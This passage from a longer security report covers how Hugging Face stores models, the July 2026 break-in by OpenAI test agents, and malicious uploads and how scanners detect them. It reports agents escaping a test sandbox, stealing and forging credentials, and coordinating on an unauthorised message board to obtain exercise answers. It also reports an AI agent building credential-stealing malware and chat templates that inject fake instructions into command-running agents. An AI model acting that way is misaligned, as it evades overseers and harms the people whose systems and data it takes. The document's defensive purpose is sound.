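But researchers can do much of this work without having their own copy of the weights. The senators asked Meta whether it had considered letting them use LLaMA through an online interface or in an isolated environment on Meta's machines, where a researcher can run experiments on the weights but take out only the results. Both options are slower and less convenient than having the files, and the company decides who gets access, which is a problem for anyone who wants to criticise it.

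OpenAI's delays are also a poor measure of how much protecting weights disrupts research, because most of the work went into containing models that run code and use tools. Requiring a second person's approval to copy a file affects far fewer people than cutting a whole cluster off from the internet. Laboratories can limit the disruption further by reserving the strictest rules for their most dangerous models. OpenAI applied its strictest controls to Astra and other cybersecurity-related work, and moved safety and alignment research to the secured systems first.

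## Hugging Face: how a published model is stored, and the July 2026 intrusion

Once a developer releases a model, the storage system must deliver exactly the files the developer uploaded to everyone who downloads it. Hugging Face says its hub hosts over 2 million models, along with 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million Spaces, which are AI applications that run on its servers.

In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's production systems and were active there for about two and a half days. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered a public model. How much self-hosters can rely on that finding depends on how the hub stores models and who can change them.

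### From upload to commit

Hugging Face builds its repositories on Git, the program that most software developers use to record versions of their code. Git copes badly with very large files, so the hub keeps weights in separate object storage and puts a short pointer to them in the repository. When a creator uploads a 14 GB model, this happens:

1. The creator's program identifies itself to the hub with an access token.
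2. It cuts the weights file into chunks of about 64 KB, roughly 219,000 of them, and computes a hash of each.
3. It checks which chunks the hub already has and skips those.
4. It packs the new chunks into blocks of 64 MB and uploads them. The hub stores each block under that block's own hash.
5. It makes a commit. For the weights, the commit holds only the pointer, which gives the SHA-256 hash and the size of the whole file.

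Hugging Face's *Upload Protocol* requires the blocks to arrive before any record that refers to them, so an interrupted upload should not leave a record pointing to missing data.

Hugging Face's *Deduplication* explains that the program slides a small calculation along the file's bytes and cuts wherever the result matches a set pattern, rather than at exact 64 KB intervals. If the creator inserts data near the start of a file, the later cuts still fall at the same places in the content, so the later chunks keep their hashes and don't need to be uploaded again. With cuts at fixed intervals, every chunk after the insertion would change. Hugging Face bought the start-up XetHub in August 2024 to get this system, according to its *Xet History & Overview*. The system replaced Git LFS, which stores a complete new copy of a file after any change.

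The space saved depends on the kind of change. Further training changes weights throughout the model. In Peng and colleagues' test, a single step changed 15% of the values. A 64 KB chunk holds 32,000 weights at 16 bits each, so if such changes are spread evenly, almost every chunk changes and the new version takes up as much space as the old one.

Hugging Face's *Storage limits* includes an example of a small change. In April 2024 someone renamed some of the tensors in a 440 MB weights file. The file stayed exactly the same size, but its SHA-256 hash was completely different. Anyone who checked a download only by its size could not have told the two versions apart.

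### Branches, tags and restricted repositories

A branch is a named line of commits. The default branch is called main, and each upload to it moves the name to the newest commit. A tag is a name for one commit, usually used to mark a release. People with enough access can move a branch, or delete a tag and recreate it on another commit, so cautious users request a commit by its code.

Git computes each commit's code by hashing the files or pointers in that version, the message, the date and the previous commit's code. A repository's history is therefore a hash chain, like the one for checkpoints described earlier, and anyone who has recorded an old commit's code would notice if an attacker rewrote the history up to that commit.

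Most repositories are public, and anyone can download their files without an account. Only the owner, or members of the owner's organisation with the right role, can see a private repository. A gated repository appears on the site, but visitors have to log in, share contact details and accept the creator's terms before they can download the files. The creator can approve requests automatically or one by one. A free account includes 100 GB of private storage, enough for several models of 7 billion parameters. The 16-bit weights of Beam would use up the whole terabyte that comes with a paid individual account.

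Gating restricts who can download a model from Hugging Face, but it can't stop those people from sharing the files afterward. Meta approved applicants for LLaMA in much the same way, and one person who had the files was able to make them public.

The hub also scans uploads for malware, though such scans miss some malicious files.

### New versions do not erase old ones

A hub repository keeps every version of its files unless the owner deliberately removes them, whereas software on a training cluster usually deletes old checkpoints as it saves new ones. If an attacker uploads altered weights, the owner can restore the previous version, and investigators can see which files changed and when.

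The same feature makes mistakes hard to undo. If a creator uploads a settings file that contains a password and later deletes the file, the deletion only adds a new commit. Anyone can still open the previous commit and read the password.

| What the owner does | What it removes | Where copies may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the file in a new commit | The file in the latest version | Earlier commits |
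| Deletes a large file from the repository's storage list | The file's contents | Downloads; the pointer and its hash stay in the history |
| Squashes the history into one commit | Earlier commits and old large files | Pull requests and downloads |
| Deletes the record of a closed pull request | Commits that only the pull request kept | Downloads |

A pull request is a change that another user proposes to a repository. The hub stores the pull request's commits separately from the main branch, and those commits include the files that were on the main branch at the time. A file can therefore remain in a pull request that did not change it, even after the owner has squashed the main branch's history.

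In the forum discussion *Will LFS related functionality come to hf_api?*, someone who appears to work for Hugging Face says that repositories are meant to keep their history and that squashing was not designed to delete data. They advise people who don't need to keep old checkpoints to put them in a temporary repository and later delete the whole repository.

In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) added storage buckets alongside its repositories, for checkpoints, optimiser states and other files that change often and rarely need a history. Like S3, a bucket does not keep the old version of a file when a program overwrites it. The hub's chunk system lets an owner copy a checkpoint from a bucket to a repository almost instantly, because only the hashes move. The owner does not have to download the file before publishing it, which is convenient but removes a point at which someone might have checked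 it. If an intruder altered the checkpoint while it was in the bucket, the repository's history would start with the altered version.

Squashing a repository's history and deleting its large files are both irreversible. This lets a creator permanently remove something uploaded by accident, but an attacker with enough access to the account could upload altered weights and then destroy the clean version. The creator would then need a copy from outside the hub to restore the model. No action on the hub affects files that people have already downloaded.

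### Leaked write tokens

An access token can be used from any computer, without a password or a code from the owner's phone. Programmers paste tokens into scripts and notebooks so that their programs can run unattended, and sometimes publish the scripts with the tokens still in them. In December 2023, Lasso Security reported finding more than 1,500 valid Hugging Face tokens in public code. Some gave write access to the accounts of large organisations, including Meta.

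Hugging Face has since added fine-grained tokens, which an owner can restrict to particular repositories and actions, such as downloading one private model. Owners have to choose these restrictions, however, and tokens with wide permissions still leak. OpenAI's August 2026 report on the July intrusion says that its agents found six exposed Hugging Face tokens in May, during an unrelated training run, and used them to create a repository. On 10 July another agent found 14 user credentials in a single public dataset, confirmed that the accounts had write access, and shared the credentials with other agents.

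The report does not identify the models those 14 users owned. An attacker could have replaced any of those models with altered weights, and the new version would have looked like an ordinary update from its creator. If a token's owner belongs to an organisation, a leak can affect far more than the owner's own work, because members can contribute to the organisation's repositories, although administrators can restrict them by assigning roles.

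A fine-grained token also makes it easier to work out the damage afterwards. If the token could write to only one repository, the creator only has to check that repository's history.

### The safetensors conversion bot

A creator who never leaks a token can still lose control through a service that has too much access. In February 2024 HiddenLayer, the security company that later reported the flaw in PyTorch Lightning, described such a weakness in a tool on Hugging Face that converted pickle weights to safetensors. The tool worked like this:

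1. A user entered the name of a repository that held pickle weights.
2. The service downloaded the weights and loaded them, which ran any code in the file.
3. It saved the numbers in a safetensors file.
4. A bot account opened a pull request that offered the new file to the repository's owner.

An attacker could upload a malicious pickle file and ask the service to convert it. HiddenLayer found that the attacker's code could then take the bot's token and use it to open pull requests in other people's repositories. Owners were used to such pull requests. The history in *Storage limits* shows a genuine one from November 2022, titled "Adding `safetensors` variant of this model", which the owner accepted. An owner who accepted a malicious one would have published an attacker's weights in the format that users regard as safe.

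The attack could still succeed only if the owner accepted the file or the user's software fetched it directly from the pull request. Comparing the proposed safetensors weights with the original pickle weights, number by number, would have exposed the change. That comparison has to be run on an isolated machine because the original file may also contain malicious code.

HiddenLayer's finding involved a common design in which a hub automatically opens files from strangers on machines that hold credentials for something more valuable. The July 2026 intruders exploited the same design in a different service.

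### The break-in from OpenAI's test

In early July, OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some of the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The models escaped the isolated test environment and reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face might store material from the exercises, including the answers, and tried to steal it.

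On 27 July, Hugging Face published a timeline of what followed, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). Schneier (2026) reproduces its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, although the agents spent the first two days outside Hugging Face's systems. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

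The agents got in through the servers that process datasets. Hugging Face lets visitors browse a dataset on its website, so these servers have to open files that anyone can upload. On 11 July an agent published a dataset that made a server expose some of its private files, including credentials. Later that day agents used another flaw to run their own commands. According to OpenAI's report, they eventually ran code on 41 of these servers.

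The servers' credentials gave access to more credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that an internal account had administrator rights over several clusters because of a configuration error. OpenAI's report describes narrower access, with administrator-level rights in one cluster and the ability to start a privileged program in another. Agents also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and staff messaging. They went from running code on one server to administrator access in under 13 hours.

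Among other things, they stole a key that Hugging Face used to sign internal access tokens. With it, agents could make valid tokens of their own. OpenAI's report says that an agent used a forged token to download a private 731 MB file about CyberGym, another set of security exercises, from a user's account. The private setting did not protect the file because the system that enforced it accepted the token as genuine.

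Private repositories also hold models that companies have not yet released, which a thief with the same access might have looked for. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The agents also read search records from the dataset server and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private repositories of Hugging Face's own code.

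Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 operations on its stores of credentials and keys. The agents still opened one record that contained 136 keys.

Hugging Face describes a single "agent", but Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident with the evaluation organisation METR, counts about 700 agents that attacked the company. The agents shared tools and stolen credentials on a message board they had set up without permission inside OpenAI's systems.

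Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI did not make the connection until 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response.

### Stolen files in public repositories

The agents used Hugging Face's own public repositories to store tools and stolen data. A threat-intelligence team describes two of these repositories in SC Media's *Dead drops in public*. The team's software listed 544 objects in the files and commit histories and copied 510 of them. The uploads spanned about eight and a half hours on 11 and 12 July.

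The repositories were public. Their files included an Amazon cloud credential that stayed valid for several hours after the agents uploaded it, and a database credential with no expiry date. Someone with no connection to OpenAI could have found and used them, although there is no report that anyone did.

The files are also an example of how hard it is to withdraw something from a hub. SC Media reported that Hugging Face had sent all the files in the two repositories to VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, where paying researchers can still obtain them. Automatic scanning protected the hub's users, but deleting the repositories would not remove the copies it created.

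### What "no evidence of tampering" rests on

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces. It makes a different claim about the company's software packages and container images (ready-made bundles for running software), which it says were "verified clean". noze reports that investigators compared the package and image files with their expected hashes. noze's summary of the later timeline says that public models were unaffected but doesn't mention a similar comparison for model files.

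SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* states without qualification that nobody tampered with any public models, which is a stronger claim than the disclosure made.

Most of the evidence comes from logs. Hugging Face matched its own records with logs recovered from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. Investigators rarely have the attacker's logs, and these make the reconstruction much stronger than one based only on the victim's records. But the company recovered only some of these logs and decoded most, but not all, of the hidden commands. noze reports that a simple search found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as investigators found after working out how the agents had disguised their data.

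An attacker who used a write token to alter a model would have had to make a commit, which the owner and the public could see. Hugging Face could have searched for commits made with tokens it knew the agents held. An agent could have removed the earlier commits by squashing the history afterwards, but the sudden loss of a model's history would have been suspicious.

An attacker with direct access to the object storage might have replaced a block of weights without making a commit. The block would no longer match the hash it is stored under, and software that recomputed the hash would detect the change. It is not clear whether the agents could have done this. OpenAI reported that agents obtained a valid pair of cloud-storage credentials and identified the bucket the credentials belonged to, but did not report what the bucket contained or whether the agents could write to it.

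Hugging Face delivers large files through Amazon's CloudFront, a network that keeps temporary copies close to users. Someone who swapped one of these copies would have affected only the people who downloaded it before it expired. Nothing suggests that the agents tried this, but neither the commit history nor a later check of the object storage would reveal such a swap.

The published accounts also disagree about Hugging Face's source code. According to noze's summary, Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches. OpenAI reports that agents changed a private code repository, proposed the change in a draft pull request and triggered an automatic job, and that the branch no longer exists. Dubach's version, that no unauthorised change reached the software Hugging Face shipped, resolves most of the conflict. The statement about models is probably also best read as a finding about what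 investigators saw in the records they examined.

The agents' aim is a better reason to believe the models are intact. They were trying to get answers to the exercises, and altering someone else's weights would not have helped. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune that every destructive cloud command the agent sent was in a trial mode that makes no changes. But the agents did tamper with files when it helped with the task, so the argument from their aim has limits. In OpenAI's own systems, they replaced a trusted container image with one they controlled, to try to get a machine they had to attack to run it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine ran it.

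No outside organization has published a check of the hub's model files. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), and their report focuses on how the agents behaved and cooperated. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, but they have not published their findings. Tampering with a public model looks unlikely on this evidence. Anyone who hosts models themselves and needs more certainty can check the models they use.

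### How a self-hoster can check a model

The best evidence is a copy of the model from before 9 July 2026. Suppose a company downloaded a model in April, and the creator has not updated it since. The company can compare the SHA-256 hash of its April file with that of a fresh download. If the hashes match, nobody changed the model on the hub in between, whatever access the intruders had. At 500 MB per second, hashing takes 28 seconds for the 14 GB model and about 33 minutes for Beam's 16-bit weights.

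The company should hash the actual files and not rely on the hashes that the download cache uses as file names.

People without an old copy of a model can often find its commit code elsewhere, because research papers, software projects and company settings sometimes list the code of the model they used. If someone published the code before July and the hub still serves that commit, its pointers must be the original ones, because changing a pointer would have changed the code. The user then compares the SHA-256 hash in the pointer with the hash of the downloaded file. This works even if the person who recorded the code has since deleted the weights.

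A copy on another hub can help show whether a model was altered only if the creator uploaded that copy separately or someone made it before the intrusion. A copy made from Hugging Face in August would match Hugging Face's version even if that version had been altered.

A model released during the intrusion has no earlier public copy to compare it with, so its users have to rely on the creator, who should still have the files from before the upload. The creator can sign those files, or at least publish their hashes on its own website, so that an attacker would have to break into both Hugging Face and that website.

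Like any hash check, these cannot detect an alteration made before the creator uploaded the model.

Creators can check for tampering more directly because they know which changes they made. They can review the commits since 9 July and compare the hash of each weights file with that of a copy kept off the hub. Hugging Face also advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts. Replacing a token stops an attacker from using it again but does not undo an earlier upload, so creators also have to check for uploads they didn't make.

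### When so many people depend on one hub

Hugging Face stores model files along with their hashes, their history and the permissions that control who may change them, so an intruder with full control of the hub could in principle give every new downloader altered files with matching hashes and history. Many programs fetch models from the hub automatically, so the altered weights could reach machines whose owners had not chosen to update. In July 2026, the agents attacked the hub, got some of the leaked credentials they used from it, and stored what they stole there.

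Spreading models across many small websites would not obviously be safer. Microsoft's storage link gave strangers write access to its models for nearly three years before Wiz noticed. Hugging Face shut out a much more capable intruder within about two and a half days of the break-in, replaced the stolen credentials and warned its users. A university department that hosted its own models would be unlikely to do as well. When a model has been downloaded millions of times, a user who is suspicious of a file can also compare it with other people's copies.

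Those copies are useful only if some of them are outside the hub's control. An organisation that depends on a model can download it once, record the commit code and hashes, test it, and serve it to its own machines from internal storage. A later intrusion at Hugging Face would not affect that copy. The organisation would have to watch for the creator's corrections itself, since its machines would no longer pick up updates. It would also have to limit who can write to that storage.

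During its investigation, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in the logs. Its staff instead ran GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on the company's own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. noze gives the version as nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4, which has the form of a Hugging Face repository name. If the investigators downloaded it from the hub after the break-in, they were using a model from the system whose integrity they were investigating. A copy saved before 9 July, or a hash recorded by someone else, would have settled whether the model had been altered.

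## The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter and the search for malicious uploads

Anyone with a free account can publish a repository on Hugging Face, so an attacker can spread malware through the hub without breaking into it. In late April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model with public weights that detects and removes personal information in text, according to The Hacker News (2026). By 7 May a fake copy of its page ranked first among the hub's trending models. Windows users who followed the fake page's instructions installed a program that stole their passwords.

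OpenAI's repository is openai/privacy-filter, and the fake one was Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The model name after the slash was identical, so a visitor had to notice the account name to tell them apart. HiddenLayer found the malware and reported it to Hugging Face, which removed the fake repository.

### What the fake page told people to run

HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's own document about the model. Only the instructions were different. They asked visitors to download the whole repository and run a file called start.bat on Windows, or a Python script called loader.py on Linux or a Mac. On Windows, this happened next:

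1. The script printed fake training messages, so it looked like a program preparing a model.
2. In the background, it fetched a command from a public website for sharing text and ran it in a hidden window. The attacker could change that command at any time without touching the repository.
3. The command downloaded a second script, which asked for administrator rights and set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next download.
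4. The second script downloaded the stealer and ran it with the highest privileges.

The function that fetched the command had a name suggesting that it checked the files for tampering. On Linux and Mac computers the command failed without an error message, so those users lost nothing.

The stealer took screenshots and collected browser passwords and session cookies, Discord login data, cryptocurrency wallets, and keys for remote logins and file transfers. A session cookie keeps a browser logged in to a website, so a thief who copies one may get into the account without the password or a code from the owner's phone. If a victim was logged in to Hugging Face, the thief might have been able to upload files to the victim's repositories.

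The program stopped running when the computer restarted, but by then it had already sent the data. HiddenLayer advises victims to erase the computer and use another device to replace every password and key that was on it.

The attackers lured victims with the promise of OpenAI's weights. The theft did not require a working copy of the model, and HiddenLayer does not report whether the repository contained one. Safetensors and PyTorch's restricted loading mode would not have prevented the theft, because the victims ran the malicious script themselves.

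### 244,000 downloads in 18 hours

The fake repository showed about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. The evidence is strong for the likes, because 657 of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns: 504 combined a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 combined an adjective, a noun and four digits.

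There is less direct evidence about the downloads. They averaged nearly four per second, which is a lot for a new repository from an unknown account, and a program can download the same file repeatedly. The number of infected computers is unknown. Inflated numbers can still lead to real infections, because they can push a page to the top of the trending list, where people who would never have searched for it will see it.

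HiddenLayer found a nearly identical script in six more repositories, which an account called anthfu had uploaded on 24 April. Their names referred to well-known models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and five of the six names included "GGUF". A GGUF file contains no script for the computer to run, but a repository with "GGUF" in its name can still include a script.

It is less clear who was responsible. One web address used in the attack also delivered a program that contacted a server known from an earlier attack on JavaScript developers. HiddenLayer calls the two attacks "possibly linked". The Hacker News reports that researchers attribute the malware in the earlier attack to Silver Fox, a Chinese hacking group, but a shared server is weak evidence that the group was behind the fake Privacy Filter.

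### Malicious pickle files that a scanner missed

In February 2025 ReversingLabs, a software security company, described two models on Hugging Face that contained malicious pickle files. It called the technique "nullifAI". Loading one of the files would have connected the user's computer to the attacker's server and let the attacker send commands to the computer.

PickleScan, the tool Hugging Face uses to check pickle files, had not marked either model as unsafe. It did not handle the files correctly because they were damaged and used a different kind of compression from ordinary PyTorch files. Python would still have run the malicious instructions before reaching the damaged part.

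The threat to ordinary users was small. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open the files either, and ReversingLabs thought they looked like a test of the method. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report on 20 January and changed PickleScan to detect threats in damaged files. A self-hoster's software should likewise refuse to load any file that its scanner cannot read.

### An AI agent that stole its own passwords

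On 24 November 2026 a new account published a model called llama-3.2-1b-tuned. The security company JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent was a hacking tool called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

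The model contained a program for stealing passwords and access keys from servers. The program could start through Python files that some software runs when it loads a model, through two pickle files, or through the chat template, a small program that prepares the text a model reads. PyTorch's restricted mode blocked the pickle files, and Hugging Face's Transformers library blocked the attack through the template. The Python files ran only if the user had allowed the repository's own code to run.

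The stealer sent what it found to another Hugging Face repository, using a write token stored in its code. A security team watching for connections to suspicious servers would have seen only ordinary traffic to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup therefore suggests blocking uploads to Hugging Face from servers that load models, while still allowing downloads.

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the model on its own machine. The stealer published the agent's OpenAI key, database password and task list, which is how JFrog learned that an agent had made it.

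Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model, which contained no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it because it had no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of any victim besides the agent.

### A trojan behind the weights

Two days later, on 26 November, Düzgün, a researcher at the security project Malspark, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. All five relied on altered chat templates.

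A chat template can add instructions for the model that never appear in the chat window. GGUF files usually contain the template, and models in other formats store it in a separate file, so this part of the attack is not limited to GGUF.

The account Mir2k uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November. Each file had a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, stored after the last of the weights. Programs that run GGUF models do not read that part of the file, so the models worked normally and loading them did not start the trojan. (The safetensors loader rejects files with leftover data.)

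The templates were clean at first. On 26 November Mir2k changed them so that the models would begin every reply with a command for PowerShell, the Windows program for typed commands. Running the command unpacked and started the trojan, which could steal browser passwords, record typing and watch through the webcam. People who had downloaded the models earlier had the trojan on their disks, but their templates did not make the models give the command.

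The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents that can run commands. It published three identical copies of a small model. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Düzgün could not recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

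Düzgün reports 2,428 downloads of the five models. The report's title calls these more than 2,400 victims, but the text explains that Hugging Face does not count people. The two models with the trojan had 1,488 and 458 downloads, and the other three had 482 together, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). The total had risen to 2,807 by the time Hugging Face disabled the repositories, according to Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026).

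On 29 November, after the repositories had been removed, the German site KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still available from Ollama, another service that distributes models for home use. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) explains that its staff compared the SHA-256 hash that Ollama listed with the one in Düzgün's report and found that they matched, so they did not have to download the model to check.

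The table compares what a user had to do in each case before anything malicious ran.

| Upload | Where the attack was | What the user had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter, May 2026 | A script beside the model | Run the script |
| nullifAI, early 2025 | Pickle files | Load the file in a program that could open it |
| The AI agent's first model, November 2026 | Python files, pickle files and a chat template | Load the model with a protection missing or turned off |
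| Mir2k, November 2026 | A GGUF file and its chat template | Run a command that the model printed |
| timdedid, November 2026 | A chat template | Ask an agent with permission to run commands a "What is" question |

### How common malicious models are

Three large scans of Hugging Face produced very different results. In *Models Are Codes*, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built MalHug, a detection system that examines the code in model files and dataset-loading scripts. They ran it for more than three months on a copy of the hub kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company.

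Protect AI, a security company that scans models in partnership with Hugging Face, published its totals in April 2025. It counted every version of a model separately and looked for many kinds of problems. Düzgün's scan took place on a single day and found only malicious GGUF models.

| Study | What it covered | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| MalHug, 2024 | Over 705,000 models and 176,000 datasets | 91 malicious models and 9 malicious dataset scripts |
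| Protect AI, 2025 | 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| Düzgün, 2026 | 3,273,389 repositories, of which 226,310 held GGUF files | 5 malicious models |

Protect AI's figure would mean that nearly 4% of repositories have problems, about 280 times the rate MalHug found. Most of that gap must come from the difference in definitions. Protect AI's "unsafe or suspicious" issues can include features that an attacker could use, such as an unusual function in a pickle file, even if the file's creator had a good reason for them. MalHug counted only models with malicious code, about 13 in every 100,000.

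Düzgün's five models amount to about 0.15 per 100,000 repositories, or 2.2 per 100,000 repositories with GGUF files. The second figure is fairer because a repository without a GGUF file could not have contained this kind of attack. The scan would probably not have counted the fake Privacy Filter's script even if the script had still been online.

A scan on one day also misses everything that Hugging Face has already removed, including the AI agent's 13 repositories, which were removed two days earlier. MalHug ran for months, so it could catch models that were online only briefly.

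Even two counts of malicious chat templates disagree. *Canary*, a web page about another scan, reports 24 malicious templates among 185,000 GGUF models, nearly six times Düzgün's rate. Its definition of malicious seems broader, since it includes templates that dishonestly suppress some of the model's output but do not infect a computer. The page gives little reason to prefer its count to Düzgün's, whose report names the five repositories and lists hashes for their files.

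Some attackers put no malware on the hub. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign that JFrog found at the end of November 2026. The attackers created at least 3,501 Spaces and 201 model repositories on Hugging Face. The Spaces advertised tools for cheating in the game Roblox and sent visitors through GitHub to an outside website, which instructed them to paste a command into Windows. Some of the model repositories were empty. Counting all 201 repositories as malicious models would give a total 40 times Düzgün's, though a scan of their files might find nothing wrong.

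Deliberately malicious model files seem to be rare, probably around one in 10,000 or fewer. That average is a poor guide to any one person's risk, which depends on where they get their models. All five of Düzgün's models were advertised as "uncensored" versions, meaning someone had removed the original model's refusals. Many such models are harmless, but they often come from people with no connection to the original creator.

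### How scanners examine a file

The simplest scanners read a pickle file without loading it and check every function it references against a list. Some use a list of forbidden functions, such as those that start other programs, while others flag any function that isn't on an approved list. PickleScan uses both kinds of list.

A list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that nobody has added to it. ReversingLabs cites researchers at the security company Checkmarx who found several dangerous functions missing from PickleScan's list. A list of approved functions can cause false alarms, because it flags any unlisted function a creator uses, even a harmless one.

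Both kinds of list classify a function by its name, although the same function can rebuild part of a legitimate model or help an attacker. More elaborate static analysis, which examines a file without running it, also checks how the file would use the function. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scanner, which follows the pickle instructions one at a time in a simulation, without carrying out the dangerous ones. It then checks whether the functions the file would call, and their inputs, make sense for loading a model.

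A third method is to run the file on an isolated machine and record what it does. HiddenLayer used such a machine to watch the fake Privacy Filter's stealer send out data. Running the file can expose behaviour that is hard to see in the code, but it takes longer, and some malware stays inactive if it detects a test machine. Loading Mir2k's models would have revealed nothing until a tester chatted with them, although a single reply would have shown the suspicious command.

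Much of this work concerns pickle, which is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%), including some created by OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

Hugging Face also runs a general virus scan, but KIberblick, citing the hub's documentation, notes that it covers only files smaller than 2 GB. One of Mir2k's models had 9 billion parameters, which take up about 4.5 GB at 4 bits each. A self-hoster can therefore infer very little about a large weights file from the absence of a virus warning on its page.

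### Measured error rates

Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners on 706 harmless pickle models from Hugging Face and on several groups of malicious files. The share of files each scanner could read matters as much as its false alarms, because a file it cannot read may contain malicious code.

| Scanner | How it judges functions | Files it could read | False alarms among the harmless files it read |
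|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Forbidden list | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | Both kinds of list | 97.5% | About 25% |
| Fickling | Approved list | 98.3% | Over 99% |

Most of the harmless files were ones for which Hugging Face had no scan result, and 21 were included because the hub had labelled them unsafe, so the sample was not random. Qin and colleagues judged those 21 files harmless, but all three scanners flagged them. The 21 files account for all of ModelScan's false alarms. Without them, PickleScan's false-alarm rate is still 22.8%.

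Fickling's rate is so high because almost every model in the sample used something that was not on its approved list. A company that loads only a few kinds of model could add the functions those models need to the list and get far fewer alarms. On an open hub, where strangers upload models of every kind, the default list is nearly useless for finding malicious ones.

The scanners also missed attacks. In one group of malicious files, ModelScan flagged none, PickleScan flagged all, and Fickling could not read any. None of the three could read the files in another group. These groups are too specialised to give an overall miss rate, but they show that a file one scanner passes may be flagged by another.

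DITTO did much better on a collection of 959 harmless models and 92 malicious ones. It read every file, found all the malicious models and raised false alarms on 0.7% of the harmless ones, or about seven. But Qin and colleagues assembled the collection and included some attacks they had discovered while studying other scanners' weaknesses, so DITTO had an advantage. With only 92 malicious models in the test, DITTO could catch them all and still have a true miss rate of up to about 3%, and attackers who know how it works may evade it more often.

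Blocking unfamiliar functions when a file loads also creates false alarms. Qin and colleagues cite a test in which PickleBall, a program that allows only approved functions, refused to load 51 of 252 harmless models. These included 36 of the 51 YOLO models tested, a popular family that recognises objects in pictures.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose that someone scans all 226,310 GGUF repositories with a tool that catches every malicious model and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones. That is seven times better than DITTO's rate for pickle files. If five repositories are malicious, the result is:

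- real alarms: 5;
- false alarms: 0.001 × 226,305 ≈ 226;
- share of alarms that are real: 5 ÷ (5 + 226) ≈ 2.2%.

About 45 of every 46 alarms would be false, even though the scanner correctly clears 99.9% of harmless repositories, because harmless repositories far outnumber malicious ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the scanner could wrongly flag only about one harmless repository in 45,000.

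The scanner would still be very useful. If a person needed ten minutes to examine each flagged repository, checking all 231 would take about 39 hours, or one working week. PickleScan's 25% false-alarm rate would produce about 56,600 alarms, which would take one person more than four years to check. Nobody would do that, and users would learn to ignore the warnings.

The share of alarms that are real also depends on which models the tool scans. If one in 1,000 models from new accounts were malicious, about half of the tool's alarms on those models would be real. A hub could therefore examine new accounts first, and a self-hoster should take an alarm about an unknown uploader more seriously than one about an established company's release.

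Chat templates are easier to review than one might expect from these numbers, because many models share the same one. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* reported over 180,000 quantised models on Hugging Face in January 2026, with about 2,600 distinct templates among them. Once a reviewer has approved a template, software can recognise every exact copy. Pillar Security argues that anyone who reads a template can spot added instructions, and that the real problem is how few people treat templates as code that needs checking.

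Data hidden after the weights is also easy to look for, because the header of a GGUF file specifies where the weights end and a program only has to compare that position with the file's length. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, makes this comparison, checks the template without running anything, and can rebuild the file without the hidden data. KIberblick had not tested the tool and advised readers to inspect its code first and run it on an isolated machine, a sensible precaution with any new security program from a stranger.

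### Checking the uploader

None of these scanners would have been much help to someone who had decided to run the fake Privacy Filter's script, but checking the account name would have been enough to spot the fake. KIberblick recommends following the link to a model from its creator's official website, because a search on the hub can return anyone's copy. OpenAI's link would have led to openai/privacy-filter.

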